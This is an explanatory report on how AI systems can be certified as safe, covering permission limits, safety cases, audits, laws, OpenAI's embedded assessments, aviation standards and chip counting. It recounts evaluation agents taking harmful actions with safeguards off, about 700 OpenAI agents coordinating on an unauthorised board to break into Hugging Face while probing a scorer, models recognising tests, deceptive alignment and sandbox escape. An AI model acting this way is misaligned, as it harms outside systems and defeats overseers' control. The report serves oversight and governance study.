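In all these tests the developers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do, so safety depended more on the permissions than it would in a normal product. Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The security failure is easier to fix than the problems in the models. Ryan reports that the company temporarily stopped many tests that give models internet access, and added real-time monitoring to the web-search tests that still need it.

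It is less certain whether the models have improved. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation with two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Both took harmful actions substantially less often, though still at what the company calls "concerning rates". In every case, they did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. They might have held back on a real network, and Anthropic is cautious about drawing conclusions either way. A certifier still couldn't rely on the models' restraint, but could rely on a correctly configured network without knowing whether the models have improved.

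### The Hugging Face incident

Output limits are harder to define and enforce for agents than for chatbots. A filter can hold a chatbot's answer for a second to check it, and a person then decides what to do with it. An agent may take thousands of actions without a person reviewing each one, and most of them, such as opening a file or requesting a web page, look harmless individually. The limits that matter often apply to the whole sequence of actions, or to what several agents do together.

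In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with about 1,200 agents, which were not supposed to communicate with one another or reach outside systems. Between 11 and 13 July, some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. METR investigated the incident independently and reported on 26 August that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

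According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company established only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. The volume of material may partly explain why this kind of oversight is slow. A person who spent 30 seconds on each of those messages would need nearly 600 hours to read them all.

METR also examined why the agents did it, and concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Kumari similarly reports OpenAI's account that the models became focused on solving the evaluation and tried to get information about it. This makes output limits harder to write, because a designer who expected cheating might have protected the answer key and written a rule against copying from it, and that rule would not have described what most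 of the agents were trying to do.

Isolation is also hard to enforce. A rule that agents must not influence one another restricts the flow of information, and by Schneider's argument no monitor can enforce such a rule exactly. Engineers have to enforce a stricter rule instead, such as that the agents share no storage or network. They then have to be sure they have found every shared resource, including those nobody thought of as a means of communication.

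OpenAI now tests its GPT-6.2 models for several of these problems, including whether agents bypass explicit denials, attack infrastructure outside their task, exceed their permissions or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. These tests check whether a model will respect a limit. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't put a model into every possible environment, so the results don't remove the need for a limit that holds when the model doesn't respect it.

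### Certifying permissions without understanding the model

Engineers who are optimistic about certification have a good answer to most of the difficulties described in this report, which is to certify the model's permissions rather than the model. They can treat the model as an untrusted component and assume it will do the worst thing its permissions allow. Banks similarly limit how much each cashier can withdraw, without needing to understand the cashier's mind.

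For the shop, the argument succeeds completely. If the agent can issue at most 20 refunds a day, then

daily loss ≤ 20 refunds × 500 dollars = 10,000 dollars

This bound doesn't depend on interpretability, benchmarks or a theory of how the model will behave. It holds even if the model makes a mistake, a customer manipulates it, or the developer replaces it overnight. The shop only has to decide whether it could bear the loss, and if it couldn't, it can lower either number.

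The same calculation works for other systems whose worst permitted action is tolerable. An agent that can read a database but not change it can't destroy the records. An agent that can only propose changes to a program for a person to approve can do no more damage than the reviewer allows, although a tired reviewer may approve many harmful changes.

Limiting an AI system's permissions stops working when a single permitted action can be very harmful. A shop's agent, for example, might need to send emails. Permissions can restrict who it emails and how many messages it sends, but they can't ensure that the messages are true and kind. The worst case for a single email is therefore the worst email the model can write, perhaps one that tricks a customer into revealing a password. A chatbot's only action is to show text to a user, so removing that permission would leave no product. Its worst permitted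 output is the worst text the model can write, so the certifier still has to assess the model's capabilities.

Engineers can postpone this by dividing the work. Schneider cites the principle of least privilege, which gives each part of a system the minimum access its task requires. One agent could read customers' files without being able to send anything, while another sends messages without seeing the files. But to be useful, the agents have to pass some information between them, and that information could include something it shouldn't. The risk stays small if they use a narrow channel, such as a form with three fields and fixed options, but not if they exchange free text.

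The reply also assumes that the permissions hold against the model they confine. A refund check is a few lines of code, and an engineer can test it thoroughly or even prove it correct. The sandbox software that isolates an agent from the network is far larger and may contain undiscovered security flaws. Whether an agent can escape depends partly on how good it is at finding those flaws, so the claim that a sandbox will hold needs new evidence each time the developer installs a more capable model. Disconnecting the machine from every network would remove much of this dependence, but most customers want a coding agent that can download libraries.

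## What regulators and auditors certify instead

When nobody can show directly that a model is safe, regulators and auditors instead check a written argument, a company's records, how engineers built a component, or the number of chips in a data centre. Concluding from any of these that the model is safe requires a further inference.

### Safety cases

A safety case puts that inference in writing. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and industries from car-making to healthcare later adopted them. A common format combines a claim, which is either true or false; evidence, such as test results, which establishes facts; and an argument explaining why the evidence supports the claim.

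A hospital that uses a model to sort its letters could write this one:

- Claim: the system sends at most one letter in 1,000 to the wrong department.
- Evidence: it sorted 3,000 test letters without an error.
- Argument: by the rule of three, 3,000 clean tests support a limit of one in 1,000. Staff drew the letters at random from last year's post, this year's post is similar, a clerk can recognise every mistake, and the hospital runs the version it tested.

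A reviewer who wants to challenge this will question the argument. If the hospital opened a children's clinic in January, this year's post is not similar, and the 3,000 letters no longer support the claim. Each step of the argument is a smaller claim that needs its own evidence.

#### Adapting the format to AI

In aerospace or rail, engineers divide a claim about a whole system into claims about its components and support those with design checks and proofs. Lee and colleagues explain that this method doesn't work for a trained model, which has no components with known functions. They add that companies use the same words differently, so two teams may mean different things by "robustness claim". They therefore sort claims, arguments and evidence into standard types and provide templates for combining them.

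One of Lee and colleagues' patterns deals with tasks that have no known correct answer. Their case study is a system that helps a government evaluate tenders. Nobody can look up which bid was best, so the developer can compare the system with people. Suppose two officials, working separately, picked the same winner in 80 of 100 old tenders, and the system agreed with an official in 82. That supports the claim that the system agrees with officials about as often as they agree with one another, but it doesn't show that any of them chose well. If officials tend to favour firms they have heard of, a system that copies this habit will score highly. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that nobody formally certified the people and older systems used as baselines.

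They also want safety cases to be updated as the system changes. One program would help the developer build the case and revise it after each round of tests. A second would let a government body or an accredited outsider check that the evidence is authentic and complete, and a registry would store the approved versions. This would help most with the last step of the hospital's argument, that the version in use is the one the hospital tested.

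#### What safety engineers object to

Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering, think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. The AI versions mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found no dangerous behaviour. An aircraft maker's safety case rests instead on decisions made throughout design and manufacture to reduce the chance of an accident, and test flights are only one part of it.

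A safety case can become "paper safety", merely confirming what its writers already believed. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. A developer who assumes a model is safe because it has passed all its tests so far could make much the same mistake.

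Feakins and colleagues found one published AI example that gives evidence for its claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but no argument linking the evidence to the claim. The hospital would be doing the same if it reported that 3,000 letters were sorted correctly without saying where the letters came from.

In their alternative, the developer first lists hazards, or possible sources of harm. It then removes those it can, reduces the likelihood or severity of the rest, and records who accepted the remaining risk. They sketch a case covering two hazards: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under observation while pursuing other goals. For each hazard, the developer must show controls during development, at release and afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues' experiment supports the emphasis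 on development, since the effect of removing hazardous biology from the training data lasted longer than that of suppressing it later.

Someone still has to choose which hazards a safety case covers. One influential AI proposal covers only catastrophes, defined as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues point out that this excludes harms such as those from sycophancy. Under that definition, a developer could have released the flattering version of GPT-4o without invalidating its safety case.

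The usual calculation also breaks down for the worst hazards. Engineers often measure risk as

risk = probability of harm × severity of harm

Feakins and colleagues propose a principle from UK safety law, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". It lets an operator stop adding safeguards once the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose an accident would kill 100 people and a new valve cuts its yearly probability from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. The valve saves an average of 0.05 lives a year, which a regulator can compare with the valve's price. If human extinction counts as infinitely severe, however, the risk is infinite at any probability above zero, and no safeguard makes it smaller. No price is disproportionate to the infinite benefit of preventing extinction, so the principle helps only after someone has given extinction a finite value,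 and people disagree widely about what that value should be.

A better method can't supply missing evidence either. As an example of risk reduction, Feakins and colleagues cite OpenAI and Apollo Research's training against covert rule-breaking, but the model may have recognised the tests that showed the improvement. A careful safety case would disclose this weakness to reviewers but wouldn't remove it. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence and that writing safety cases harms their thinking. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence throughout development, and that Greenblatt is describing paper safety.

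In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. Developers would then have to argue for safety while they can still change the training, as safety engineers want, but the finished model would not exist yet. They could test saved versions from earlier in the run and argue that their sandboxes and monitors would contain an unsafe model, but neither would show how further training will change the model.

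### Audits and levels of assurance

A safety case is the developer's own argument, and outsiders have little reason to trust it unless someone independent checks it. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors verify AI companies' safety claims and compare the companies' practices with their own policies, the law and industry best practice. Suppose a company states that it tested whether the final version of a model could help with biological weapons once its refusals were removed. An auditor can look for the test logs, confirm which weights the testers used and repeat some of the tests. These checks establish that the company did what it said, but not that the tests were good enough to reveal whether the model could help, though auditors under this proposal could also set their own criteria.

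The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, information security, and broader social effects such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the whole company, because a model can do damage before its release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal evaluation, so an audit limited to OpenAI's public products would have missed them.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies.

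| Level | What the auditors rely on | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company, mainly about one system | The best of current practice, recommended as a minimum |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, fewer of the company's own statements, and a look at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, across all relevant systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
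| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels measure how confident an auditor can be in the findings, not how safe the model is. An AAL-4 audit could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. AAL-1 audits, the strongest available today, still depend on the company's honesty, so a company could hide its worst results and receive a clean report.

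#### Who pays and who chooses

In many industries the company under audit pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Choice makes this worse. Suppose five auditors would each, independently, overlook a certain fault 20% of the time. A company that hires one of them at random has a 20% chance of a clean report. If it can sound out all five and hire the most favourable, the chance is

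1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

even though no auditor has been dishonest. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that prevent companies from shopping around like this. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and the industry. They call other ways of paying auditors an urgent subject for study, and propose a nonprofit body to audit the auditors and withdraw their accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the accountants who audit American listed companies.

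Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI companies, so they stand to benefit from more audits. They also know better than most people what kinds of access AI companies refuse to give.

### What laws and pledges require

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model, including with simulated attacks. It must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission can demand information and impose fines, but it does not certify the model as safe.

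California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies more on public disclosure. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Companies can be fined for breaking their own frameworks, but they decide most of what the frameworks say, so they can make compliance easier by keeping their commitments vague.

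An early version of another California bill, SB 813, came closer to creating a real certificate. It would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. A developer could then have used the certificate as a defence in some lawsuits over injury or damage. This would have given companies strong reasons to seek certification and to prefer an undemanding certifier.

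The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. The Associated Press and Forbes report that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, describes its part as agreeing to independent assessments of its safety controls.

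| Rule or pledge | What someone checks | What people would have to infer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | That the developer evaluated the model and dealt with the risks it found | That the evaluation found the important risks |
| SB 53 | That the developer published a framework and followed it | That the framework is strict enough |
| SB 813, early version | That the model meets a private certifier's standard | That the standard is sound and the certifier impartial |
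| White House accord | That controls exist and an outsider has assessed them | That the controls work, and that the assessor saw enough to tell |

States can also sue after something has gone wrong. ITPro reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, calling the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit doesn't require a theory of how a model works, because the harm has already happened and can be examined directly.

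### Inside OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Earlier investigators had much less access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' findings were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

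On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilot agreements with four organisations. The agreements include some of the safeguards that Brundage and colleagues had asked for, such as cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

| Assessor | What it examines | Length | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Four months | OpenAI selects the employees it can talk to |
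| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not announced | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | It cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The models' internal activity during training | Not announced | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

#### What the assessors agreed to

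Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read the models' raw reasoning, many transcripts and the company's safety case documents. Transluce says this access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more, and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and can ask for non-public information to be removed from Transluce's report, but an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full version.

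Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will study subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that the team is to assess:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring out subversion.
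3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI used them internally.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, someone could detect it.

Together these would make a respectable safety case, but the first three are claims of absence, which need evidence from everywhere subversion could have happened. The third covers every internal use of the models. If one incident had occurred and Apollo saw half of the records, Apollo would have a 50% chance of missing it, and a higher chance if OpenAI chose which half to show.

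According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo gets relevant code and data and the results of reinforcement learning runs, and it can question versions of models saved partway through training. This access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report that it did.

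#### The objections

Critics replied that this was far from what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. She thinks these conversations matter because employees point out what assessors have overlooked. According to Mother Jones, METR had written in October that an assessor should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.) Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted by thezvi, had watched outside assessors negotiate over small improvements in access and asked colleagues why this was necessary, given Altman's promise.

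OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for assessments of this kind and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Some restrictions are reasonable, since a company has to protect its model weights and its employees' private messages. But most of the restrictions also make it easier to hide bad news, and an outsider can't tell which purpose a particular refusal serves.

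#### The December dispute

In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained publicly that OpenAI was not giving Apollo the access it had committed to. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering only one part of one model's training. Outside experts told TechCrunch that this would prevent Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's systems do what their developers intend.

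Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. Chen was also disappointed by what he called an attempt to influence decisions while talks were continuing. He said the evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Elbadil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026) reports that another OpenAI employee, known as roon, described the part in question as the complete training run of a frontier model.

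Both descriptions may be accurate, because Chen confirmed that the run is a reinforcement learning run, which is a complete run but only one stage in making a model. Access to it could support a claim about the incentives in that run, which is close to the first of Apollo's four claims. It would give little support to the third, about how models behave when OpenAI's staff use them. Apollo had planned to cover training incentives first and the other claims in a second report, so what it can establish about those claims depends largely on what OpenAI allows later.

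Neither side has publicly named a specific request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders cannot judge who is right. Nightingale expects Apollo to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Such a report would still be useful if it explained why, and Apollo secured the right to do that. But a company with a poor safety record could easily prefer an inconclusive report to a critical one, unless customers or regulators treat a missing conclusion as a failure.

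### Machine learning in aircraft

Aviation regulators have made certification possible by limiting it to a small part of machine learning. The draft standard from SAE International and EUROCAE, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, goes no higher than Level C, the middle of five software levels, and excludes reinforcement learning for now. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning likewise covered only systems that assist a pilot or work alongside one, leaving more autonomous ones for later.

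Engineers can't trace a model's weights to requirements, so they document its training instead. For a system that reads runway signs, they first define the conditions it must handle, such as dusk, rain, glare and worn paint. They then show that the training and test images cover those conditions, and that the finished model reads signs accurately enough in images not used in training. An examiner checks the definition, the data and the results, and infers that the model will read signs equally well at a real airport in the same conditions, which are the only ones the certificate covers.

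One reason for stopping at Level C may be the amount of testing that higher levels require. Aviation usually allows a failure this severe about once in 100,000 flight hours. By the rule of three, 300,000 hours without a failure would support that limit, and a thousand copies running at once could complete them in less than two weeks. The most critical functions would need three billion hours. Even at Level C, this approach suits language models badly, because nobody can list the conditions of use for a system that answers any question.

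### Inspections between states

An auditor can return the next year, and a court can punish a company that lied, but rival governments have fewer ways to hold one another to an agreement. If two countries agreed that their armed drones would never attack without a person's approval, inspectors could visit an airbase and confirm that the software always waits for approval. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth pointed out in 2022 that the country could change the software once the inspectors had left. An update could take minutes, and the drone would look the same from the outside. The problem is much smaller with missiles, because a country that has destroyed 100 of them in front of witnesses can't rebuild them overnight.

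A hash would show whether the software had changed, but only if someone could check it on every drone at any time, and few armed forces would allow a rival such access. Matthew Mittelsteadt noted in 2021 that AI software is hard to read, so inspectors may not be able to tell what it would do even if they have the files. A country also has good reasons to withhold the files, since they could reveal how to defeat the weapon.

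#### Counting chips

People who work on international agreements, including the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in 2025, have therefore turned to things that inspectors can count, chiefly specialised chips and the computation used for training. A common estimate for the training of a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is under the EU's threshold. Doubling the tokens to 20 trillion raises the total to about 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over it.

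A modern AI chip might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 10,000 of them would take about 29 days to perform 10²⁵ operations. Ten thousand chips fill a large building, use several megawatts of electricity and come from only a few manufacturers. Inspectors can count them, compare the number with sales records and seal or monitor them without reading any code. They use the number of chips and their running time to infer the largest model a country could have trained there. The inference fails if the country has another data centre that the inspectors don't know about, or if it trained a model while claiming the chips were only answering users' questions.

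Even a perfect count would measure computation, and what other countries fear is capability. The two often rise together, but several things can separate them:

- Training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10²⁵ operations can be matched two years later with a ninth as many, far below the threshold.
- The choice of data matters, since filtering can keep a model from learning a subject without reducing the computation.
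- A better harness can raise a finished model's score without any further training, as it did for GPT-6 Astra.
- A little further training can remove a model's refusals or add a skill, using too few operations to notice.

A computation threshold thus works better for deciding which developers to examine than for deciding which are safe. It suits that purpose because a developer can calculate the figure before training starts, when nobody can yet measure what the model will be able to do. The EU uses its threshold in roughly this way. A developer above the line can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can classify a model below the line as posing systemic risk if its abilities justify it. An arms-control treaty could hardly leave that much to judgment, because each side would expect the other to argue for exemptions. It would probably have to use a crude number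 that both sides can verify, and lower it as training methods improve.
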